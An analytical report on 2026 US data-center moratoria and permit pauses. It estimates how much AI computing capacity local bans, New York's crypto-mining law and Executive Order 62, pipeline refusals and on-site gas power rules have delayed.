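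Congress has looked for a way to address complaints about electricity bills while letting construction continue. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider charging data centers of 100 MW or more the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause. Levi complained that the bill singled out his industry, and Senate Democrats later blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lopsided vote is weak evidence of how members view a moratorium, since a member can vote to lower electricity bills and still want a halt. Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy* that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee and fast-tracked the bill, remained firmly opposed to a pause after the elections. He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take over the House.

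## How much capacity have moratoria delayed?

By October 2026, local moratoria had probably delayed about 2.3 GW of American data centers, by SemiAnalysis's estimate. That is about 6 percent of the 38 GW it expected to open in 2027. Both SemiAnalysis figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

Other published figures sound far larger. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in just three months at about $130 billion. Sightline Climate (2026), a market-research firm, expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 to miss the end of the year. The three organizations counted different projects and different causes of delay:

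| Estimate | Projects counted | Causes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | US proposals, early 2026 | Local opposition | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Sightline Climate | Announced projects above 50 MW, worldwide, due in 2026 | All | 30–50 percent of 16 GW likely to be late |
| SemiAnalysis, as Tom's Hardware reported it | US projects in areas with a local moratorium | Local moratoria | 2.3 of 21 GW likely to be late |

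### Data Center Watch's dollar totals

Data Center Watch counted $156 billion in affected investment for all of 2025, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*, so opposition affected nearly as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole previous year. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the same quarter, from 396 to 833. The number of groups then grew more slowly. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 843 groups in the second quarter, and 45 affected projects worth $68 billion. Those 45 projects equaled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter, so the drop in affected investment may partly mean that developers proposed fewer projects.

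These dollars are hard to convert into gigawatts because some developers include chips in their announced prices. Meta's Louisiana campus, at more than $50 billion for 5 GW, costs roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, and at that price $130 billion would pay for 13 GW. But a gigawatt of top-end chips costs perhaps three times as much as the buildings and equipment around it, so if every announced price included chips, $130 billion would pay for only about 3 GW.

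The total also combines canceled projects with projects delayed by a few months. Even a blocked project may be revived, since developers have begun suing over refusals and, according to TechRadar, have won some cases.

Opponents mostly stop early-stage projects. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, write that opponents often block a proposed rezoning but rarely slow a project that is funded and under way. Their examples of early-stage projects include one that the developer Compass withdrew in Prince William County, Virginia, and several rejected rezonings in Georgia. Nearly all such projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid.

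Developers propose far more data centers than they can build. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator had requests from large users for more than 410 GW, mostly for data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 GW. Stopping an early proposal can still matter, since it might otherwise have been built, but it does little to reduce total construction while so many others are waiting. It would do more if good sites became scarce.

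The Financial Times published a lower count in October, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). It found at least 47 large American projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that officials had refused, since the start of the year. The newspaper blamed power shortages and trouble raising money as well as permit problems. These causes are difficult for outsiders to separate, and a developer that has run out of money may blame local opposition instead.

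### Sightline's late projects

Sightline, which renamed itself Currence in June 2026, tracks data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. Early in 2026 its list had 777 projects totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, totaling 16 GW, were due to open that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Developers had made no visible progress on the other 11 GW since announcing it. A large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of that 11 GW was unlikely to open on time. In 2025, 26 percent of the expected capacity was late. For 2026, Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent to be late, or roughly 5 to 8 GW.

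Local opposition is only one cause of the delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) also lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment, and a Sightline analyst mentioned a labor shortage to Latitude Media (2026). In New Jersey, for example, a developer promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running by mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute this to late equipment and slow installation, and mention no opposition at that site. Very few of the late projects had been cancelled. As of February, Sightline knew of only nine, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

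By spring, Sightline's estimate had become a widespread claim that half of America's data centers planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, which used Sightline's numbers, and to the stronger headlines other outlets gave the story.

They also consider Sightline's list badly incomplete. By their count, the two largest builders alone had more than 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 21 GW in 2026, more than Sightline listed for the whole world. A list based on announcements misses ordinary projects that nobody advertises and includes ambitious ones that were never going to open on time. Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus with only 50 MW due in 2026, but some public forecasts counted the full 1.2 GW in that year. When the first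 phase fell behind, those forecasts would have shown a delay 24 times too large.

The two firms disagree less than it seems, because both doubt that many announced data centers will be built. Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, estimate in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that developers will never build about half of the announced American capacity. SemiAnalysis leaves the least likely projects out of its forecasts or places them in 2028 and later, so it has much less capacity to report as late.

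*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the 30 to 50 percent estimate in July, under the Currence name. The underlying numbers, including the 777 projects, were the same as in the winter, so the article does not independently confirm the estimate.

The firms also differ on 2027. In the spring, Sightline counted 21.5 GW of capacity announced for that year, with only 6.3 GW under construction, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, in an advanced stage of construction for 2027. Builders may have started some of these after the spring, but most were more than half finished by October, so much of that capacity was probably already under construction when Sightline made its count.

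### SemiAnalysis's project-by-project audits

SemiAnalysis takes a project seriously once the developer has at least two of three things: control of the land, a source of power, and permits. The firm uses software to monitor thousands of government and utility websites for new filings. It compares the filings with satellite images, visits some sites, and follows opponents' groups on social media.

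SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with local restrictions. It counted a project as facing delay if the developer needed an approval before the pause ended and the local government had stopped giving it. In September 2026, about 20 GW of capacity was in these areas, and 1.5 GW of it faced delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). In October, 21 GW was in these areas, and 2.3 GW of it faced delay.

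About a ninth of the capacity in moratorium areas was therefore likely to open late, and the delayed amount had grown by half in about a month. Three projects accounted for all 2.3 GW, so a delay at one more gigawatt campus would raise the total by more than 40 percent. The October audit left out a statewide permit freeze in Texas, which SemiAnalysis considers the biggest risk to its forecast.

The 6 percent figure compares amounts of capacity and doesn't account for timing. Some of the 2.3 GW may have been due after 2027, and a delayed data center usually opens eventually. If all three projects were each delayed by six months, the country would have 2.3 GW less capacity than planned for half a year and then catch up.

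The percentage also depends on SemiAnalysis's high forecast for 2027, when the firm expects more than 50 GW to open worldwide. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thought an earlier forecast of 43 GW was too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) is also more cautious, forecasting a little over 100 GW worldwide in five years. If Gerstner is right and the American share stays the same, about 19 GW will open in the United States in 2027, and 2.3 GW would be 12 percent of that. But Gerstner called his number a hunch, and SemiAnalysis has photographs of half-built campuses to support its forecast.

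SemiAnalysis says its customers include the world's largest technology companies, large energy and industrial companies, and Wall Street's largest investors. These customers use its forecasts to make billion-dollar decisions and would lose money if the forecasts left out real delays. SemiAnalysis has also warned them about specific late projects, such as Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas. But many of these customers benefit when investors believe the buildout is on schedule, and SemiAnalysis keeps part of its method secret.

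The other two organizations also have customers. Currence's customers include Microsoft, BlackRock and the utility Southern Company. Data Center Watch gives away its totals and sells the project-level data, and its reports on political risk are presumably easier to sell when the risk looks large. Outsiders have to pay to check any of the three estimates project by project.

I would trust SemiAnalysis's audits most on the narrow question of moratoria, but they do not measure everything that opponents achieve.

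Estimates of the capacity delayed by moratoria leave out projects that counties refused in ordinary votes, projects that developers withdrew to avoid such votes, and projects that nobody proposed because a moratorium was already in place.

### Why most local moratoria catch little

Many moratoria cover places where nobody was about to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers, and no planned projects beyond an early stage, in four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoria by April 2026 (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a growing number of governments that act before any developer applies. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, paused construction for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, which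 is outside the Superior council's jurisdiction.

Even when a real project is planned in an area with a moratorium, the site may be exempt, or vested rights may protect a developer who already has the permit.

Some developers don't need the blocked approval until after the moratorium ends, so it may not delay them. A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, while a moratorium usually lasts one year. If a county stops issuing building permits for a year in June 2026, a developer who planned to apply for one in August 2027 can spend that year on designs, grid studies and equipment orders without losing any time.

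Equipment shortages can also reduce the delay a moratorium causes. Several makers of large electrical equipment have no free capacity for three or four years, and a grid connection in some cities takes seven to ten years. A developer who is already waiting for a transformer loses little time to a one-year moratorium. If the moratorium ends the project, the manufacturer can sell the transformer to the next buyer in line, whose project may then open sooner.

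All this assumes that pauses end on schedule. If the county in the example renewed its moratorium for another year, the developer would lose about ten months. Independence County, Arkansas, which had no proposal pending, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031, long enough to outlast most developers' plans. Developers also can't wait out the permanent bans that voters passed in November 2026. The bans may have little effect on capacity in 2027 but a larger effect on the number of sites available at the end of the decade.

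### Maine's bill and Project Jupiter

Maine's vetoed statewide moratorium, LD 307, would have stopped very little. It covered data centers of 20 MW or more, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 MW planned in the entire state. Their figure presumably leaves out the project at the old mill in Jay, since Governor Mills would not have needed an exemption for a project under 20 MW. Even if the Jay project were 100 MW, it would equal only about 0.25% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects nationally in 2027.

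Opponents had much more effect on Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, as part of Stargate, a group of data centers Oracle is developing with OpenAI and SoftBank. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that the campus would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues do not expect it to get power until 2029. They do not list a moratorium among the causes of the delay.

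The campus was to generate its own electricity at two gas plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source and needs a stricter permit. The developer asked for limits of 248.90 tons at one plant and 249.97 at the other. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and thought the proposed limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026 they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to change its application. A month later, the developer dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

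Fuel cells also run on gas, and the site had no pipeline. The pipeline company had asked FERC for a fast-track approval and had agreed to deliver gas by August 15. Then several things went wrong:

- On March 20, New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land.
- On April 13, FERC's own staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Environmental groups joined the case.
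- On May 13, the deadline for resolving the objection passed.
- On May 15, FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided state land. The company answered in sworn filings that no workable route existed.

The planned pipeline would carry enough gas to generate very roughly 2.4 GW in fuel cells. Problems with this one pipeline may therefore delay about as much capacity as all the local moratoria in SemiAnalysis's October audit. Local opponents contributed to the delay by slowing each step, but state and federal agencies issued the decisive refusals. The developer also made itself vulnerable by choosing a site that needed a new pipeline. Oracle has not accepted the later date. In September it warned its partners that power might be late but kept its opening date, according to iNews24.

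### Why 2028 could be different

Data-center capacity planned for 2027 is hard to stop because much of it is already under construction. SemiAnalysis expects 33.8 GW that year in the 20 states with the most new capacity, and builders had started about three quarters of it by November 1, 2026. For 2028, the firm forecasts 62.2 GW nationally, most of which builders have not started. Developers still need approvals for that capacity, and more of those approvals now depend on state governments. Oregon, for example, has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027.

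Before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues studied 13 states that account for 43.5 GW of the 2028 forecast. Ten of them were electing a governor. Of the 20 nominees, nine wanted to pause new construction and eleven wanted to set conditions on it. Both groups were split about evenly between the parties. The analysts worried less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and then build.

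States where at least one nominee wanted a pause have about 30 GW of capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive nominee won every race, 5.7 GW of that would be in states whose winner had supported a pause. Most of the 5.7 GW is in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees campaigned for one.

Texas accounts for most of the difference between 5.7 and 30 GW, because it has nearly 30 percent of the national forecast, or about 18 GW. Governor Greg Abbott, the Republican nominee, could end the state's permit freeze once officials finish their reviews. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a moratorium until the legislature passed new rules. Barkin and colleagues thought her moratorium could add five to nine months.

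After the elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is three times SemiAnalysis's entire forecast for 2028, so it must include projects for later years and probably many that nobody will build. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects no national moratorium and considers accumulating local decisions the real constraint on builders.

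If the 30 GW in states that might pause construction slipped at the rate found in the October audit of local moratoria, about 3 GW would be late, or 5 percent of the 2028 forecast. A statewide pause would probably delay a larger share, since a developer who has not started building has fewer rights for a court to protect. If half of the 30 GW slipped, 15 GW would be late, nearly a quarter of the year's forecast. That would require the new governors to keep their promises and their pauses to last too long for developers to work around.

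## New York's pauses on crypto mining and data centers

New York has twice paused environmental permits to limit computing that uses a lot of electricity. A 2022 law stopped new air permits for some of the power plants that supplied cryptocurrency miners, and in July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused several kinds of permits for large data centers. The first pause is over, so it gives some idea of how well a state can restrain an industry through its power supply.

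### The 2022 crypto-mining law

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies rely on proof-of-work, a contest in which miners' computers make huge numbers of guesses to solve a puzzle. The first to solve it adds the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earns new coins. The puzzle gets harder as more computers join, so a miner has to use more electricity to keep earning the same share of the coins.

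Some miners got electricity by setting up next to old fossil-fuel plants. The sponsors of the 2022 law objected to companies restarting retired plants to power mining, according to a statement published by the New York State Senate. One sponsor, Assemblymember Anna Kelles, argued that cryptocurrencies could confirm transactions in ways that use far less electricity.

Environmental groups campaigned for the bill, including Seneca Lake Guardian, which was already fighting a mining operation on that lake. The crypto industry lobbied against it. Perianne Boring, who led the trade group Digital Chamber of Commerce, said lawmakers would normally study an industry before restricting it, according to WENY's *New York to Become First State in the Nation*. Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations* reported that other industry advocates warned firms would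 leave for other states. The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 27.

Kelles's first version, which the New York State Senate (2021) also publishes, would have paused the operation of mining centers. The version that passed in June 2022 regulated the power plants instead. It was much narrower, but the state could enforce the pause through a permit it already issued.

The final text, from the New York State Senate (2021), barred the Department of Environmental Conservation, the state's environmental regulator, from issuing new air permits to power plants that burned carbon-based fuel and supplied any on-site power to proof-of-work miners. The ban lasted two years from the day the law took effect. It set no minimum size and applied even to plants that sold most of their electricity to the grid.

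The department could still renew an existing plant's permit unless the renewal would let miners use more electricity. The law also applied only to applications filed after it took effect. Hochul signed it on November 22, 2022, more than five months after it passed, so companies had plenty of time to file exempt applications.

Miners who bought their electricity from the grid could continue operating and expanding. TeraWulf began mining bitcoin with grid power in 2022 at a closed coal plant site beside Lake Ontario, and kept expanding there throughout the pause. It has since converted much of the site to AI. The law also would not have stopped a gas plant from powering AI chips, because it defined the restricted activity as a competition whose rising difficulty increases energy use, which describes proof-of-work mining but not training a model.

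The law also ordered a statewide environmental study of proof-of-work mining. The department had to find out where the miners were, how much electricity each one used and which fuels produced it. It then had to assess:

- greenhouse gases and other air pollution
- the likely growth of mining in the state
- the effect on the state's climate targets, which include cutting emissions by 85 percent by 2050
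- water use and harm to lakes and rivers
- public health, both near the mines and across the state
- social and economic costs and benefits

The final study was due within a year. The department also had to allow 120 days for public comment on a draft and hold hearings in eight regions, which left about eight months for collecting the data, writing the draft and revising it.

### Greenidge and the end of the pause

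The best-known plant of this kind was Greenidge, on Seneca Lake in the Finger Lakes. It burned coal until 2011, reopened as a gas plant in 2017, and began mining bitcoin on a large scale in 2020. It can generate a little over 100 MW, roughly a tenth of what a gigawatt AI campus needs.

The moratorium did not apply to Greenidge's main permit dispute, because the company had applied in 2021 to renew its air permit. Even if it had applied later, the moratorium would have allowed a renewal as long as the company kept its mining at the same level. New York's 2019 climate law was a more serious threat, because it requires state agencies to consider whether their decisions are consistent with the state's emissions targets. In June 2022, the department refused to renew the permit, saying that the plant now ran mainly for miners and that its emissions conflicted with those targets.

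Greenidge appealed and kept its plant running, since New York lets a company operate under an old permit while it contests the refusal of a new one. The department upheld its decision in May 2024, and the company sued. That November, a state judge ruled that the climate law allowed the department to refuse an air permit, but threw out this refusal because the department had not properly considered whether the plant's operation was justified. The two sides settled in late 2025, and Greenidge got a new permit with lower emissions limits.

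The two-year pause expired in November 2024, the same month as the court ruling, and the legislature did not extend it. The pause was supposed to give the state time to study the industry, but the study had apparently missed its deadline by then, so lawmakers had no final findings when deciding what should follow.

One useful part of this history for people who want to slow AI is that New York singled out one kind of computing and restricted its power supply through an ordinary air permit, and no court struck the law down. The judge's reading of the climate law may be more useful to them, because that law applies to any gas plant, including one built for AI. But Greenidge mined bitcoin for more than three years after the state denied its permit, which shows how long a determined company can keep running while it fights a refusal.

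AI companies would also be harder to restrain than miners because they are richer and less sensitive to the price of power. Electricity is most of a miner's running cost, so losing a cheap source can end the business. A gigawatt AI campus might spend half a billion dollars a year on electricity at ordinary industrial prices, but its buildings and chips could cost $40 billion. Its owner would rather pay double for power than leave the chips idle. A law that blocked on-site gas generation but allowed grid power would therefore slow an AI company only if the grid had no spare capacity.

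### Hochul's order of July 14, 2026

In May 2026, Hochul told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium," and said she did not want to be inhospitable to a growing industry (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The legislature passed a moratorium in June, and Hochul announced her own in July. She said the scale of the 30 applications pending in the state had helped to change her mind.

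Hochul made the pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world". New York voters supported the pause by two to one in an August poll by Siena University. In September, 63 percent said they would not want a data center near them even after the pause ended. But in an October poll by Quinnipiac University, only 2 percent of likely voters called AI data centers the most important issue in the race.

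Under her Executive Order No. 62, the environmental department must stop processing permits for building or expanding data centers that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The affected permits include some for wetlands, air, water and stormwater, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Unlike the 2022 law, the order applies to applications that developers had already filed, unless the department had declared them complete before July 14. The reason for this cutoff may be that New York law sets deadlines for the department to decide complete applications, which a governor cannot cancel.

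The order also applies whether a data center gets its power from the grid or from its own gas plant. In that respect it is much broader than the crypto law, which did not apply to TeraWulf.

Several kinds of projects can still go ahead:

- **Projects that need no discretionary permit.** A discretionary permit is one that officials can refuse or attach conditions to. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, sees "a clear path forward" for a project that needs only simple registrations or coverage under existing general permits.
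- **Projects that need only local approval.** The order leaves towns and counties free to issue their own permits.
- **Exempt facilities.** The order does not cover data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

A company that trains frontier models could try to use the research exemption by claiming that its data center is mainly for research. The exemption lists quantum computing and biomedical research as examples, and the order separately protects Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's universities computing power for AI research. The state would probably reject the company's argument, given why Hochul issued the order, but the wording does not rule it out. At least one very large project has already escaped the pause, according to Compute Forecast's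 *New York Banned Data Centers*.

While the permits are on hold, the Department of Public Service, which works with the state's utility regulators, must study data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. It must also take public comments and hold a hearing. The study may be slow. *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) reports that Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, expects getting reliable data to be the hardest part, since figures for individual data centers are often missing or inconsistent. The crypto study faced the same problem at the start.

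The study's questions cover how to build data centers but not whether more powerful AI is dangerous. Jonathan Koomey, an energy efficiency researcher, told Randolph that the state needs some data centers and should ask where to put them. Hochul also described herself as "pro-technology, pro-innovation" in a debate.

The state already advises host communities to ask developers for $1 million in local benefits per megawatt, according to Campbell, or $1 billion for a gigawatt campus. That amount would transform a small town's budget but add up to about a fortieth of the developer's cost for the buildings and chips.

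### How much New York's order delays

As of May 2026, data centers had asked New York's grid operator for nearly 12 GW, including more than 8 GW requested in 2025, according to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* gives a narrower count of 28 large data centers totaling 9.7 GW. Those projects would use an average of nearly 350 MW each, seven times the order's threshold.

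The order has delayed far less than 12 GW, because many of these projects would never have opened and others do not yet need a state permit. If the order delayed about a ninth of the requested capacity, the rate SemiAnalysis found in areas with local moratoria, it would hold up about 1.3 GW. That estimate may be too high, because the state's list includes unlikely projects, which SemiAnalysis excluded before calculating its rate. It may also be too low, because a developer can't avoid a state order by moving to the next county. A reasonable guess is around 1 GW.

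A gigawatt is a lot of capacity for one governor to delay with a single order, but developers plan to build far more in Texas. *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers*, from the law firm Thompson Hine, predicts that the delayed projects will crowd the queue for grid connections once permitting resumes, which could prolong the delay after the pause ends.

### The legislature's stricter bill

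On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would impose a one-year pause on state environmental permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more. It would exempt projects already under construction and renewals and modifications of existing permits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

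Hochul issued her order after talks with legislators about this bill, and Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that she was still negotiating over the bill. By late October she had not said whether she would sign it, and she has until the end of the year to decide.

| | 2022 crypto law | 2026 order | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits paused | New air permits for fossil-fuel plants supplying miners on site | Discretionary state environmental permits for building or expanding data centers | State environmental permits for new data centers |
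| Threshold | None | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Main exemptions | Earlier applications; renewals that do not increase mining; miners on grid power | Applications complete before July 14; research, education, manufacturing and medical facilities | Projects under construction; renewals and modifications |
| Duration | Two years | Until the state finishes its study, which officials expect to take up to a year | One year |
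| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order | Statute, if the governor signs |

The lower threshold would make little difference to frontier AI. A gigawatt campus is far above either limit, and the order, like the Sanders bill, counts neighboring sites as one data center. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* lists thresholds proposed in other states, from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Minnesota and Vermont. A frontier campus would exceed all of them. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles explains that she prefers 20 MW because smaller data centers can also harm the environment and the local economy.

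The difference in duration matters more. The crypto pause ended on a fixed date whether or not its study was ready, but under Hochul's order, permits stay on hold until the Department of Public Service finishes its study, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). If the new study runs as late as the old one, the pause could last well beyond a year. But the department answers to the governor, so a governor who wanted to restart construction could press it to finish early or withdraw the order.

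An executive order is also easier to challenge in court than a statute. Thompson Hine expects lawsuits over whether the governor has the authority to halt permits and whether some developers already have a right to build, though nobody had sued when the firm published its analysis. The legislature could settle the question of authority by passing a law, as it did for crypto mining in 2022.

The bill's other provisions would outlast its one-year pause. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that large data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and that the bill might affect data centers that are already open. Regulators would have to create a separate class of utility rates so that data centers pay the electricity, drinking-water and wastewater costs they cause. In her order, Hochul only asks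 regulators to consider ways to protect other customers.

The AI companies apparently expect the legislature's bill to cost them more than Hochul's approach. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Campbell that it supports her approach over the bill. That makes sense, because a company can often plan around a one-year pause, but a gigawatt campus required to get a third of its electricity from wind would have to buy the output of about a gigawatt of turbines for as long as it stayed open.

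## On-site gas power and the Texas permit freeze

If a utility refuses to connect a data center, the developer can still bring in gas by pipeline and generate electricity on site. The refusal therefore slows AI only if on-site power is slow to build, scarce or very expensive.

In Sterling, Virginia, the local utility said it could not connect the data-center company Vantage to the grid for many years, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines. They have run at all hours since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Some neighbors live a few hundred feet away and compare the sound to jet engines. Vantage still plans to connect to the grid eventually.

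### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust past blades that spin a generator. Some turbines at data centers are adapted jet engines. Reciprocating engines have pistons, like a car's engine, but can be more than 45 feet long. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, but they do emit carbon dioxide.

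Utilities usually prefer bigger turbines in plants that also use the waste heat to make steam and generate more power. Such plants can turn more than 60 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, but Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the wait for heavy-duty turbines at three to seven years, compared with 90 days for fuel cells.

Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, compared the smaller machines for SemiAnalysis in December 2025:

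| Equipment | Power per unit | Wait for delivery | Time to install | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | Weeks, for small units | $1,500–1,800 |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | Weeks to 10 months | $1,700–2,000 |

Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for turbines to be built. A developer who orders them only after the utility says no may wait two years, still less than the seven years a grid connection can take in parts of Virginia. Developers who can't wait rent truck-mounted units, buy used turbines or try unusual suppliers. Crusoe, one of these developers, placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and had never sold a power generator.

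On-site power also tends to cost more. Rabobank estimates $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine on-site technologies with grid power and found none cheaper. An efficient gas plant can produce electricity for $47 per megawatt-hour, but Curcio's figure rises to about $114 with the other costs of supplying a complete site.

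Rabobank's prices imply an extra cost of $40 million to $660 million for a gigawatt campus running all year. AI companies can easily afford this. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so even the highest extra cost equals about three weeks of revenue. A developer who opened one month earlier by burning gas would recover the first year's extra cost.

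Gas supply is harder to fix with money. GW Ranch, a 7.65 GW complex planned in West Texas, could use 1 to 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is 4 to 7 percent of the 2025 output of the Permian Basin, one of the world's most productive gas regions, according to a Rice University researcher quoted by The Texas Tribune. Developers therefore tend to build near gas fields. A site farther away may need a new pipeline, as Project Jupiter did in New Mexico, and the project then depends on every agency and landowner along the route.

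### Planned and operating capacity

Developers have built very little of the on-site power they have announced. *Bypassing the Grid* counts 59 American data centers that plan to generate a combined total of about 90 GW for themselves. As of mid-2026, four were doing so, with a total of about 2 GW. Its author, Thomas, runs Cleanview, which tracks energy projects through permits, company filings and satellite images.

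Other organizations report more planned capacity. In March, the research firm BloombergNEF found about 114 GW of planned on-site gas power at 115 projects worldwide, almost 90 percent of them in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, counted 189 GW in the United States alone by the end of June, about twice as much as six months earlier. Jenny Martos, a researcher there, told Axios in *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) that it was nearly impossible to guess which proposals had a real chance.

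Thomas's breakdown supports that caution. About 60 percent of the 90 GW has only been announced or is in early planning, 36 percent has permits, and about 1 percent, or roughly 0.9 GW, is under construction. BloombergNEF's figure for capacity under construction is much higher, at 7.5 GW, probably because the counting methods differ. Thomas also lists about 7.8 GW at data centers where builders have started on the site but not necessarily on its power plant.

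Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW of on-site power to be operating by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects run into permit trouble. In the best case, about 10 GW of that would open during 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of data centers to open in the United States that year, so on-site power could supply at most about a quarter of that new capacity.

Forecasts for later years differ widely. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) suggests that on-site power could pass 40 GW by 2028 and serve more than half of the data centers opening each year. S&P Global expects on-site plants to meet only 22 to 32 GW of data-center demand by 2030. If the higher forecast is right, refusing grid connections will soon affect less than half of new construction.

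### Permits for a private power plant

A data center that runs its own power plant instead of relying on the utility usually needs more approval from the environmental regulator. Approval time depends heavily on the type of permit. Pandey and colleagues warn that an air permit can take a year or more, even in Texas. But a developer near San Antonio applied for 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, on December 23, 2025, and had a permit by January 14, 2026.

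Texas issues minor permits to small polluters such as dry cleaners and gas stations without public notice, a comment period or an environmental study. *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received such permits for on-site power since 2024, mostly for backup generators. More than half had estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just under the level that would have required a public process. One data center got permission to emit 99.8 tons a year where the limit was 100.

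Crusoe used minor permits for ten turbines and 62 diesel generators at the Stargate campus in Abilene, where it is building data centers for OpenAI. The next year it applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that Crusoe should have applied for everything at once, and that splitting the project might violate federal policy. Crusoe says the first ten turbines are only for backup, though the permits allow continuous use. Much of the campus was already built by the time neighbors could comment on the larger plant.

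Ohio also made on-site power easier to build. A 2025 state law created a 45-day approval for on-site plants, with no public notice or hearing. Since the utility AEP Ohio ended its pause on new data centers that year, it has required each one to pay for at least 85 percent of the power it requests, over a period of 12 years. Meta and EdgeConneX are now building 736 MW of gas power near Columbus, and Ohio leads the country in on-site capacity under construction. Thomas attributes this partly to the utility's inability to keep up with demand.

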